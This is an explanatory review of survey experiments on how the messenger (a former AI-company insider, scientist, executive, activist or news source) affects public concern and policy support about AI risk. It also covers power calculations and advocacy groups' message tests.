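# Experiments comparing former AI insiders with other messengers on AI risk

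## How an experiment compares messengers

Public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe come from former employees of the companies that build the most capable systems, current executives of those companies, scientists outside them, and activists who campaign for regulation or a halt. In research on persuasion, the messenger is the person or organization that an audience takes to be speaking. A messenger effect is the difference in an outcome, such as support for a safety law, when the same message is attributed to one messenger rather than another.

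The messengers of most interest here are former insiders, people who worked at an AI company and have left it. They might persuade through insider status, the fact of having worked there. A stated sacrifice, meaning a loss the audience hears they bore, might add to this effect. Examples include lost pay or forfeited equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the company). No published experiment appears to have included a former AI employee among its randomly assigned messengers. The evidence therefore comes from experiments on related questions, and readers need to know how those experiments work to judge how far the results apply to former insiders.

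### Why the messenger might matter

A former employee of an AI company has seen its unreleased systems and internal practices, and no longer answers to it. But listeners may suspect a grudge, or wonder whether what the person knew a year ago is still true.

A scientist offers expertise, often without a company salary, but people who study AI may not fully share science's good reputation. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of US adults to compare perceptions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists scored lowest on a composite measure that included credibility, prudence and lack of bias.

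Executives know their companies' plans best, but their motives are the hardest to read. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be hurting the business, but the warning could also help it. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), such talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with fundraising. Audiences may divide over how to take these warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard an argument based on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. However, the groups involved no random assignment, and Engagious describes no comparison in which someone else made the same argument, so we can't tell whether the conservatives were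 rejecting the executives or the claim.

An activist usually has no product to sell but has a cause. Listeners can guess what an activist will say about AI, so they may learn little from hearing it.

These are all plausible guesses, but several imply opposite effects for the same messenger. To find out which are right, researchers have to change the messenger and keep everything else the same.

### The basic design

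Researchers usually compare messengers with a survey experiment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that they randomly assign respondents to two or more conditions, so differences in the answers reflect the effects of the conditions plus some random noise. Each randomly assigned group is called an arm. In a test of AI warnings, people in every messenger arm would read the same passage except for one line, which would identify the author as a former researcher at an AI company, a university scientist, an executive or the head of a campaign group. A control arm would read nothing, or something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same questions. Random assignment gives the arms roughly the same mix of ages, politics and prior worry about AI. An ordinary poll on whom people trust has no randomly assigned groups to compare, and it measures what people think of a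 messenger, which may differ from how much that messenger changes their views.

This design dates back at least to Hovland and Weiss (1951), *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students short articles on four topics, each with an author or periodical named at the end. For example, an article saying that an atomic submarine was (or was not) feasible was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what they took to be an unrelated survey, then again immediately after reading and four weeks later.

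The share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the share in which it moved away, was 23.0% with trusted sources and 6.6% with distrusted ones. The gap of 16.4 points is large, but it is based on 61 students and varied a great deal by topic. It was 36 points for submarines, while the distrusted source did slightly better on the future of cinemas. After four weeks, the overall figure had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Most survey experiments measure opinion within minutes of the reading, when a messenger effect of this kind would be largest.

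Hovland and Weiss also noted that, with two named sources and no neutral one, they could not tell whether the gap arose because Oppenheimer helped the argument or because *Pravda* hurt it. They leaned towards the second explanation and called for a neutral baseline. A comparison between a former AI employee and an AI executive would have the same ambiguity. If the former employee won by five points, the executive might simply have put readers off, in which case an unsigned text would have done as well as the former employee's.

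A careful experiment therefore needs two baselines. Comparison with a group that gets no message shows whether the text has any effect, and comparison with a group that reads the text without a name shows whether a given messenger strengthens or weakens that effect. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) used an actor's voice in place of the unsigned text. Participants heard speeches on immigration by Presidents Obama and Trump, or an actor reading the same words.

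Much of what a former insider can offer is testimony, such as what the safety team reported and what management did next. A university scientist could not sign that text, so an experimenter who wants identical wording must limit the message to claims that any of the four messengers could make. The experiment then cleanly measures the effect of the name on the message, but it may understate the effect former insiders have when they speak freely.

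### Credibility and concern

Researchers can ask participants whether they find the messenger credible, how worried they are about AI, and whether they would support a given policy. The first answer may not be a good substitute for the other two. In an experiment with 2,580 British WhatsApp users, reported in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that attributing news messages to BBC News made them more credible. But Arceneaux (2025), in *Popularity or partisanship*, found that cues to a source's credibility did not by themselves shift the political attitudes of American teenagers or adults.

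Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, measured both things in the same people. They invented a news outlet, "24hr Nation", because a real newspaper's name carries familiarity and party associations as well as credibility. They told some participants that the outlet had won an award for independence and met every standard of a media watchdog, and told others that it had won a mock award for bad journalism and violated basic standards. A third group saw only the name and logo. Participants then saw either opinion pieces from the outlet or articles on unrelated subjects such as hiking.

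The descriptions changed how much participants trusted the outlet. The damning one lowered trust by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and about half of the effect on opinions of the outlet remained some six days later. The outlet's reputation made no significant difference to how persuasive its article was on short-time work, a scheme under which the state tops up wages when firms cut hours. A good reputation made the conservative articles on gun rights and trade protection more persuasive, although the result for guns weakened once the analysis adjusted for participants' characteristics. A bad reputation also seemed to make the trade article more persuasive, which is hard to explain with a simple account of credibility. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess concluded that they had found no consistent effect on persuasion, but acknowledged that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

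There are good reasons why a messenger may affect credibility ratings and worry about AI differently. Asking participants how credible a messenger is comes close to asking them to repeat the description they have just read. Their worry about AI depends on much else, including what they believed beforehand and whether the argument makes sense to them. A reader can find a former researcher honest and still think she is mistaken. Another may have been so worried already that the message could not increase their worry.

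An argument may also be equally persuasive whoever readers think wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. Most believed the label they were given (94.6% in the AI group, 89.3% in the human group). Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference.

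Concern can also rise without trust. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) describes Musk's warnings about AI as having resonated with many respondents, most of whom did not trust him to manage the risk. This is a consultancy's interpretation of its own poll, and trusting someone to manage a risk differs from believing his warnings about it. The result is still a reason to measure concern directly.

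### What a departing researcher combines

A researcher who quits an AI company and warns the public typically has inside knowledge, is willing to speak against her own interest, has no remaining stake, and has made a personal sacrifice. News coverage tends not to distinguish these four properties, but an experiment should, because some of them cannot easily be true of the same person at the same time.

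When an employee who holds equity in her company says that its work endangers the public, her shares may lose value if people believe her and governments act. Her warning is an against-interest statement, a claim that would harm the speaker's own interests if believed. If she then resigns, forfeits the shares and repeats the warning, it no longer threatens her wealth. The evidence of her sincerity is now the forfeiture. It is a costly signal, an act that an insincere person would be unlikely to perform.

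| Speaker who warns about AI | Inside knowledge | Warning threatens own holdings | No remaining stake | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving employee with equity | yes | yes | no | not yet |
| Former employee who kept the equity | yes | yes | no | salary at most |
| Former employee who had sold the equity | yes | no | yes | salary at most |
| Former employee who forfeited the equity | yes | no | yes | yes |
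| University scientist without company ties | no | no | yes | no |

Real cases don't fit neatly into the rows. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, but Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He therefore gave up money but kept a stake in the industry. Others may risk a loss that never happens. OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity unless they promised not to criticize the company, but Altman said it had never enforced the clause (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Someone who refused to sign still took a real risk, and an audience could reasonably count that as a sacrifice or not.

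What listeners believe about the speaker's interests matters most. Someone who thinks that talk of doom raises an AI company's valuation will suspect the current employee in the first row of promoting her company. With that listener, only a speaker who has given up the shares can avoid suspicion, and giving them up matters mainly because it removed the speaker's financial stake.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that people who learn one fact about a case revise their beliefs about other facts. For example, people told that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is. Readers told that a messenger is a "former employee" will probably make similar guesses about why she left, what she gave up and how she votes. If one group is told only that she was an insider, many readers in it may already imagine that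 she made a sacrifice. Comparing them with a group told about a sacrifice would then understate the effect of sacrifice.

### Effect sizes and what a study can detect

Experimenters report a messenger effect in one of two units. For a yes/no outcome, they use percentage points. If 50% of one arm supports a law and 56% of another does, the effect is 6 points. For ratings on a scale, they often divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread, so that results from five-point and hundred-point scales can be compared. For a yes/no outcome, SDs can be converted to percentage points, because an outcome with a share *p* of yeses has an SD of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). When opinion divides evenly, the SD is 0.5, so 0.1 SD equals 5 points. When only 10% say yes, the SD is 0.3, so 0.1 SD equals 3 points.

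Any estimate comes with a margin of error, which a 95% confidence interval expresses. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. In the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label produced 1.04 points less movement than the human label, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. Zero lies inside, so the difference is not statistically significant. The interval also shows what the study can rule out: a human advantage much above 3 points is hard to reconcile with the data, while an advantage of 2 points is entirely possible. Set against a shift of 9.74 points, that is a small messenger effect at most. (The 9.74 is itself a change from before to after reading, without an arm that read nothing, so part of it may come from asking people the same question twice.)

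Before running a study, researchers work out the smallest detectable difference, which J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, calls the minimum detectable effect. For two arms of equal size it is

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people in each arm. The factor √(2/*n*), multiplied by the SD, is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated difference and the true one. The 2.8 combines two requirements. A two-sided 5% test declares a difference significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. For a real difference to clear that bar 80% of the time (the conventional level of power), it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

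With 500 people per arm, the smallest difference the study can detect is about 0.18 SD (2.8 × √(2/500)). The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the same figure for 1,000 observations split evenly. For a yes/no question with a baseline of 50%, 0.18 SD is about 9 points, the difference between 50% and 59% support.

Nine points is a large effect to expect from changing a byline. If the true difference were 5 points, this study would detect it only about one time in three. The estimate would have to be above 6 points to count as significant, so a significant result would overstate the difference. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people. Detecting 5 points requires nearly 1,600 people per arm, and detecting 3 points requires about 4,400. Asking for opinions before the message as well as after reduces the number needed, because it removes much of the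 spread between individuals. Gallegos and colleagues did this, and planned to detect a difference of 3 points on their 100-point scale with 500 people per label.

Adding more messengers to an experiment makes a false positive more likely. Four messengers make six pairs, and even if none of them truly differed, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one pair would appear to differ significantly at the 5% level. Researchers guard against this by choosing in advance which comparison they care about or by applying a stricter test.

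The same arithmetic helps explain why studies so often seem to find an effect on credibility but not on concern. Suppose the words "former AI researcher" raise a messenger's credibility by 0.5 SD, and each SD of credibility adds 0.2 SD of concern. The label then raises concern by 0.1 SD, or 5 percentage points on a question that splits respondents evenly. A study with 500 people per arm would almost certainly detect the gain in credibility but would miss the gain in concern about two times in three.

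## Experiments that varied the source of information about AI risk

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which participants are randomly assigned to receive the same warning about AI from a former AI employee or from someone else. A campaign may have run such a test privately, and researchers may have one under way. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a specialist in nonprofit communications reported looking for groups that study both messages and messengers for AI safety and finding none, but admitted to being an outsider who might have missed something.

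What exists instead is a handful of experiments with other messengers, other subjects or both.

### A former insider's essay in a survey of AI experts

One randomized experiment included a warning by a former insider, though it was designed to compare arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. Each respondent then received one of four passages at random and rated the statements again.

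One passage came from Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and summarized the fear that advanced AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Another came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whose essay deals mainly with the dangers of other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the near future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. The fourth, a WIRED magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it did not discuss existential risk.

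Each author had a different text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Aschenbrenner's background from that of his argument. Field chose Aschenbrenner's essay for its vivid scenario. If the essay worried readers more than Russell's passage did, the scenario alone might explain the difference.

The groups were also small, with about 28 people per passage, so the smallest detectable difference is roughly 0.75 SD. Before the reading, answers to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI had an SD of 1.19, so the effects of two passages would need to differ by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. If these answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, adjusting for them would reduce the detectable difference to about half a point, which is still large for one short passage. On another statement, that technical AI researchers should be concerned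 about catastrophic risks, 77% of respondents agreed before they read anything, so there was little room for any passage to raise the figure.

Field also describes interviews that Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI experts in 2022. Machine-learning researchers preferred material aimed at people like them, which tended to come from other machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. This could mean that they listen to their peers or that they like technical writing. Showing them a philosophical essay by a former AI company researcher would be a good way to test which explanation is right.

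*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at an event at Harvard, before and after it, to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because the study surveyed only one audience, it can show that opinions moved during the event but not whether other speakers making the same case would have moved them as far.

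### Scientists and journalists on AI's environmental impact

A much larger experiment varied the source and kept the text almost constant, but it was about AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans on the online panel Prolific. They preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. A control group of 426 people read nothing about AI, and the rest each read one of four short texts, with about 430 people per text.

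The positive texts described how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% when combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. The negative texts compared AI's electricity needs with those of countries. Putting AI into every Google search, for instance, would use 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much as Ireland consumes. For some readers, the texts attributed this information to a scientist or a scientific study, and for others, to a recent news article. A few later words changed to match the source, and each version linked to a real publication of that kind.

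Participants then rated how they thought AI would affect the environment, from −100 (negatively) to 100 (positively). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.4 points when citing scientists (95% confidence interval 13.5 to 27.3) and by 20.7 points when citing the news (13.7 to 27.6). The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when citing scientists (20.9 to 35.8) and by 30.4 points when citing the news (22.9 to 38.0).

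These figures compare each group with the control group. Brodeur and colleagues do not give intervals for the messenger effect, here the scientist version minus the news version, but their standard errors are enough to work them out. Random noise in the control group shifts both estimates together, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The estimate that pools the two messengers shows how much noise they share. If *a* and *b* are the standard errors for the scientist and news versions, and *c* is the standard error for the pooled estimate, then

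standard error of the messenger effect ≈ √(2*a*² + 2*b*² − 4*c*²)

For beliefs about the environment after the positive text, *a* is 3.51, *b* is 3.55 and *c* is 3.14, so the formula gives 3.25 points. As a check, it also reproduces the *p*-value of 0.036 that Brodeur and colleagues report for the only messenger effect they found, on a question about fridges.

The table applies this formula to four outcomes, each on a scale from −100 to 100. A positive messenger effect means the average was higher with the scientist, whether or not the text was pushing it upward.

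| Outcome | Content effect (positive text minus negative text) | Scientist minus news, positive text (95% interval) | Scientist minus news, negative text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will help the environment | 49.9 | −0.3 (−6.6 to 6.1) | 2.1 (−5.5 to 9.6) |
| AI will help humanity | 12.3 | −5.0 (−11.8 to 1.7) | 0.9 (−6.4 to 8.1) |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −9.7 | 3.5 (−2.9 to 9.9) | 4.3 (−1.9 to 10.6) |
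| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 21.7 | −1.9 (−8.3 to 4.6) | 3.7 (−3.3 to 10.7) |

The content of the text affected beliefs about the environment far more than the messenger did. Readers of the positive and negative texts ended up 50 points apart, while the messenger changed the average by about 2 points at most. Even at the ends of the intervals, the messenger effect is less than a fifth of the content effect.

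Before reading, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47, and the other groups gave similar ratings. Despite this gap of nearly 28 points, the source made no detectable difference to what participants came to believe about AI and the environment.

The conclusion is much less secure for regulation, the outcome that most resembles support for an AI safety law. The content effect there, the difference between good and bad news, was only 9.7 points, and the estimated messenger effects, 3.5 and 4.3 points, were more than a third of that. Brodeur and colleagues describe the messenger's impact as minimal, which fits the results on beliefs about the environment well. On regulation, the intervals are too wide to distinguish a minimal messenger effect from one as large as the content effect.

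The group sizes explain why. Comparing 431 people with 427, or 430 with 429, can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.19 standard deviations. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the smallest detectable difference is about 9 points on the regulation question. These comparisons would have missed a messenger effect half as large as the content effect about two times in three.

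The pattern on regulation is also odd, because support was higher when the source was scientists than when it was the news after both texts, even though the positive text lowered support. The average difference was 3.9 points, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to 8.4, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, citing scientists did not make the texts more persuasive in general. Perhaps mentioning them made readers think of AI as a subject for expert oversight.

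Brodeur and colleagues found one statistically significant messenger effect among their 14 outcomes. The positive text increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more when it cited scientists. Two texts and 14 outcomes give 28 messenger comparisons, so one or two should reach significance by chance. However, the scientist version also did better on thermostats, washing machines and security cameras. The same people answered these similar questions, so the results add less support than four separate ones would, but a small advantage for scientists in promoting these appliances is plausible.

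Several features of the design would make any messenger effect small. The scientist had no name, university or record of achievement, and the journalist was only "a recent news article". Readers of the news version could reasonably have guessed, correctly, that researchers had produced the figures. Brodeur and colleagues asked participants to recall the source but do not report the results. A final question, which asked what the study was about, gives indirect evidence that some people noticed the source. People in the news and control groups were more likely than those in the scientist groups to choose "media bias". Without the recall results, it is hard to know how much of the null result came from readers who barely noticed the source.

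An average could also hide opposite reactions, since scientists might persuade people who trust them and put off people who don't. Brodeur and colleagues planned to examine how the effects varied with trust in scientists and news media, but left this analysis for later. They cite a similar null result from Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019), who gave households information about home heating from four messengers that differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger made no difference, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect.

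Participants received 75 cents each, so 2,300 responses cost about $1,725 before the platform's fees. Cost is therefore unlikely to explain why there has been no direct test with former AI employees.

### How far energy use can stand in for catastrophe

Messenger effects could be larger for catastrophic AI risks than Brodeur and colleagues found for electricity use, because readers who cannot judge a claim have more reason to judge the person making it. Someone who doubts that AI uses as much electricity as a country can follow the link or look up another estimate. That isn't possible for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, which depends on predictions about future systems and sometimes on claims about unreleased ones that only people inside the companies can check.

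Messenger effects could also be smaller, because some readers find the idea of AI causing human extinction too far-fetched to accept from anyone. A summary from DIZH, a digitalization programme of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings did not displace their concern about current problems. A messenger who does not increase concern about a familiar risk might still lead people to take an unfamiliar one seriously, or might fail to make it plausible at all.

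Readers were unusually easy to persuade about the environment. The control group's average of 8.5 was close to the neutral point, which suggests that many people had no firm view of AI's effect on the environment. One paragraph with specific numbers moved the average by 20 to 30 points. When an argument is that effective by itself, its source may add little. By contrast, warnings of catastrophe usually have weaker evidence, and readers usually have stronger prior opinions about them.

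After the negative text about electricity, people rated AI's likely effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did (interval 4.1 to 16.9), so bad news about one harm seems to have affected how they saw AI in general. This rating is the outcome closest to catastrophic risk, and the scientist and news versions gave almost the same result. But a person who expects AI to harm humanity may be thinking of pollution or unemployment, and the intervals allow a messenger effect of several points in either direction.

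The choice of messengers limits the comparison even more than the choice of subject does. Scientists and journalists both passed on published figures, and neither had private information, a financial interest in the answer or anything to lose by giving it. The experiment is good evidence that crediting scientists instead of the news adds little to a strong, checkable argument, but it has almost no bearing on whether readers would respond to someone who had seen an AI company's internal work or had given up money to talk about it.

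### Six sources in a Chinese experiment

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment from April 2026 that varied both the source of information about an AI risk and whether the risk was visible or invisible. This design can test whether people rely more on the source when they cannot observe a risk for themselves. In the experiment, 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system.

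The dataset is public, but there appears to be no public paper reporting the results. Anyone can use the data to compare the six sources on how credible participants found the post and how much they feared AI, which is close to concern. Participants also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post, so an analyst can look at changes in those ratings as well as differences between groups.

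The comparison between scientists and AI companies is the most relevant to warnings from insiders, because a company's warning, like an executive's, could look like an admission or like advertising. It is less relevant to warnings from former employees, who often speak because the company would not.

Two design choices make the results harder to interpret. Every participant saw a post about an AI risk from an identified source, with no control group or unsigned post for comparison. A gap between two sources could therefore mean that one increased the post's influence or that the other reduced it, the same ambiguity as in Hovland and Weiss's comparison of Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Participants also had to view the post for 40 seconds, which may have made them pay more attention to the source than they would while scrolling.

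The larger problem is the sample size. Zhang reports a total of 635 people across 12 conditions but not the size of each group. An even split would put about 53 people in each, and uneven groups would make the following figures slightly worse.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and invisible risks, across all sources | about 318 | 0.22 SD |
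| Scientists and AI companies, across both risks | about 106 | 0.38 SD |
| The same, with a correction for testing all 15 pairs of sources | about 106 | 0.52 SD |
| Scientists and AI companies, for one kind of risk | about 53 | 0.54 SD |
| Whether the gap between scientists and AI companies depends on the kind of risk | about 53 in each of four groups | 0.77 SD |

If answers on the seven-point fear scale have an SD of 1.3, average scores for messages from scientists and from AI companies would have to differ by about half a point for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To detect an effect of visibility on this gap, the gap would have to be a full point larger for one kind of risk than for the other, and few messages of any kind have effects that large.

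A null result on scientists and AI companies would therefore not rule out a messenger effect of almost 0.4 SD, twice the smallest effect Brodeur and colleagues could detect. For a yes/no question that divides opinion evenly, that is 19 percentage points. Trust in AI is rated twice, and if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one would reduce the detectable difference in trust to about 0.27 SD. Zhang lists no earlier rating of fear, the outcome closest to concern, so the same adjustment does not appear to be possible there.

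A significant result would also call for caution, because a study with groups this small will probably exaggerate any modest effect it detects. The participants would come from an online panel in China, where people may see the government, AI companies and the press quite differently from people elsewhere.

### Expertise and stories in emails to state legislators

Former insiders and scientists usually offer different material as well as different credentials. An insider can tell a story about what happened at a company, while a scientist can explain research. A field experiment with American legislators provides some evidence on whether one attracts more attention than the other.

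For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether an email told a story, supplied expert information or gave only background on the think tank, and whether it emphasized technological competition or ethics, which made six emails. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The expert emails came with fact sheets. All six emails invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

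Schiff and Schiff measured whether offices clicked on links, registered for the webinar or attended it. They found that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the background email. They concluded that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Legislators also engaged equally with the ethical and economic versions.

These percentages are relative to engagement in the control group, so the absolute effects depend on how common engagement was. If 10% of control offices had engaged, for example, the rates would be 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with a story. With roughly 2,400 offices in each group, the smallest detectable difference between those two rates would be about 2.7 points, and the experiment would miss a true difference of 2 points nearly half the time.

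The same think tank appears to have sent all the emails, so the experiment compared messages rather than messengers. It suggests that an insider with a good story can hold legislators' attention at least as well as an expert with a fact sheet. A click doesn't show whether legislators would believe the insider or vote differently afterwards. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, so the same emails may attract less interest as more states pass laws. Researchers could use this design to test messengers by sending one story under different signatures and measuring webinar registrations instead of survey answers.

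## Message tests by AI advocacy groups

Some groups that campaign on AI risk have tested their own messages. They have mostly studied what a warning should be about, and seldom who should give it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes a test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI regulation. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a larger test in March 2026, which a technology entrepreneur summarizes in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot.

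| Test | Participants | What differed between versions | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Message (type of harm and style of appeal) | Which messages people found most and least compelling |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Message (type of harm) | Willingness to act, and signatures on a real petition |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | Message, with an appeal to experts in one version | Self-reported change in concern and in support for regulation |

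Only Wilson's pilot changed anything like the messenger, and it changed the argument at the same time.

### How the Seismic test ranked messages

The Seismic test used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to rank 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

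Two picks reveal a lot. Someone who chooses A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, has put A above the other three and D below them. That settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves open only whether B beats C. MaxDiff also prevents people from giving every message a high mark, as they often do on rating scales. A simple score for each message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

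If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best a quarter of the time and as worst just as often, so its score would be zero. With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough to measure small differences in preference.

Jobs scored highest on average, and the three messages about children also did well, with little variation among them. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

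The test scored the 18 messages only against one another. Every "most compelling" pick comes with a "least compelling" one, so the scores average zero however good the messages are. Warnings about extinction ranked last but may still persuade people. Since the test had no comparison group that saw no messages, it can't show how much any theme raised concern.

Respondents also judged messages rather than acting on them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore lead to less political action than its score suggests.

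Each theme's result also depends on only three messages. One mental health message, in which a chatbot user describes losing touch with reality, did badly enough to pull down the theme's score, while the other two averaged about zero. The low-scoring message is written as first-hand testimony, which former insiders also offer. But its speaker is anonymous and claims no expertise, so its failure is weak evidence about how former insiders would do.

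### Why existential risk came last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The team draws all three from research on other subjects and acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

A lack of personal connection explains the weaker results for extinction messages better than avoidance of death does. Most people can picture losing a job or worrying about a child. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, though these weapons also kill people on a huge scale. The children theme was among the strongest, though focus groups discussing it repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide. If personal connection is the reason,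 a former insider could help by describing something that happened inside a company, which is at least more concrete than a forecast. But readers may find events at an AI company as remote from their lives as extinction.

The test's messages varied in theme and in tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, but the test did not compare messengers. An appeal to consensus can mention experts, but it also changes the wording, so its score cannot isolate the effect of the messenger.

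Adding bylines to a MaxDiff test would be easy, but the results would be hard to use. Respondents would see the same warning from a former employee and an executive side by side and choose which messenger they preferred, which is close to asking whom they trust. Outside the test, people usually hear from one messenger at a time, and the experiments on credibility and persuasion described earlier suggest that a preferred source may not change more minds.

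Outside the test, Trippenbach and colleagues do offer some evidence about prominent messengers. They argue that warnings by authority figures have not mobilized the public. One of their examples is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk signed by many well-known people, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news coverage linked chatbots to suicide.

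This comparison is a weak test of messengers. The authority figures were mostly talking about extinction, so the unpopular theme may explain the poor result, and nobody knows how many searches the same warnings would have attracted if unknown people had given them. Search data also don't show whether people who heard Hinton believed him.

### Social Change Lab's trial

The Social Change Lab trial randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harms to relationships and 14 for human extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

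The essay's summary gets parts of the Seismic research wrong. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction leaves no hero or victim to root for, but their third reason is the lack of a personal connection. It also cites Seismic for a fall in concern about losing control of AI from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing partly on Seismic's survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

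The index's top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scale sets the strongest harm at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Extinction might have had one-seventh of the effect of environmental harm, but only if zero represents people who read nothing. The petition figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

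*How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a Social Change Lab funding proposal on Manifund, appears to describe the plan for this trial. If the final trial kept the eight conditions proposed there, each would have had about 433 people, and the smallest detectable difference between two harms would be about 0.19 SD, or about 8 percentage points for a petition that a quarter of people sign. The gap between environmental harm and extinction may well be larger than this, but the order of the harms in the middle of the index could be partly chance.

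Messages about extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. This gives some confidence that extinction is a weak way to recruit people. The top results differ less than they seem to, because Seismic did not test the environment as a theme.

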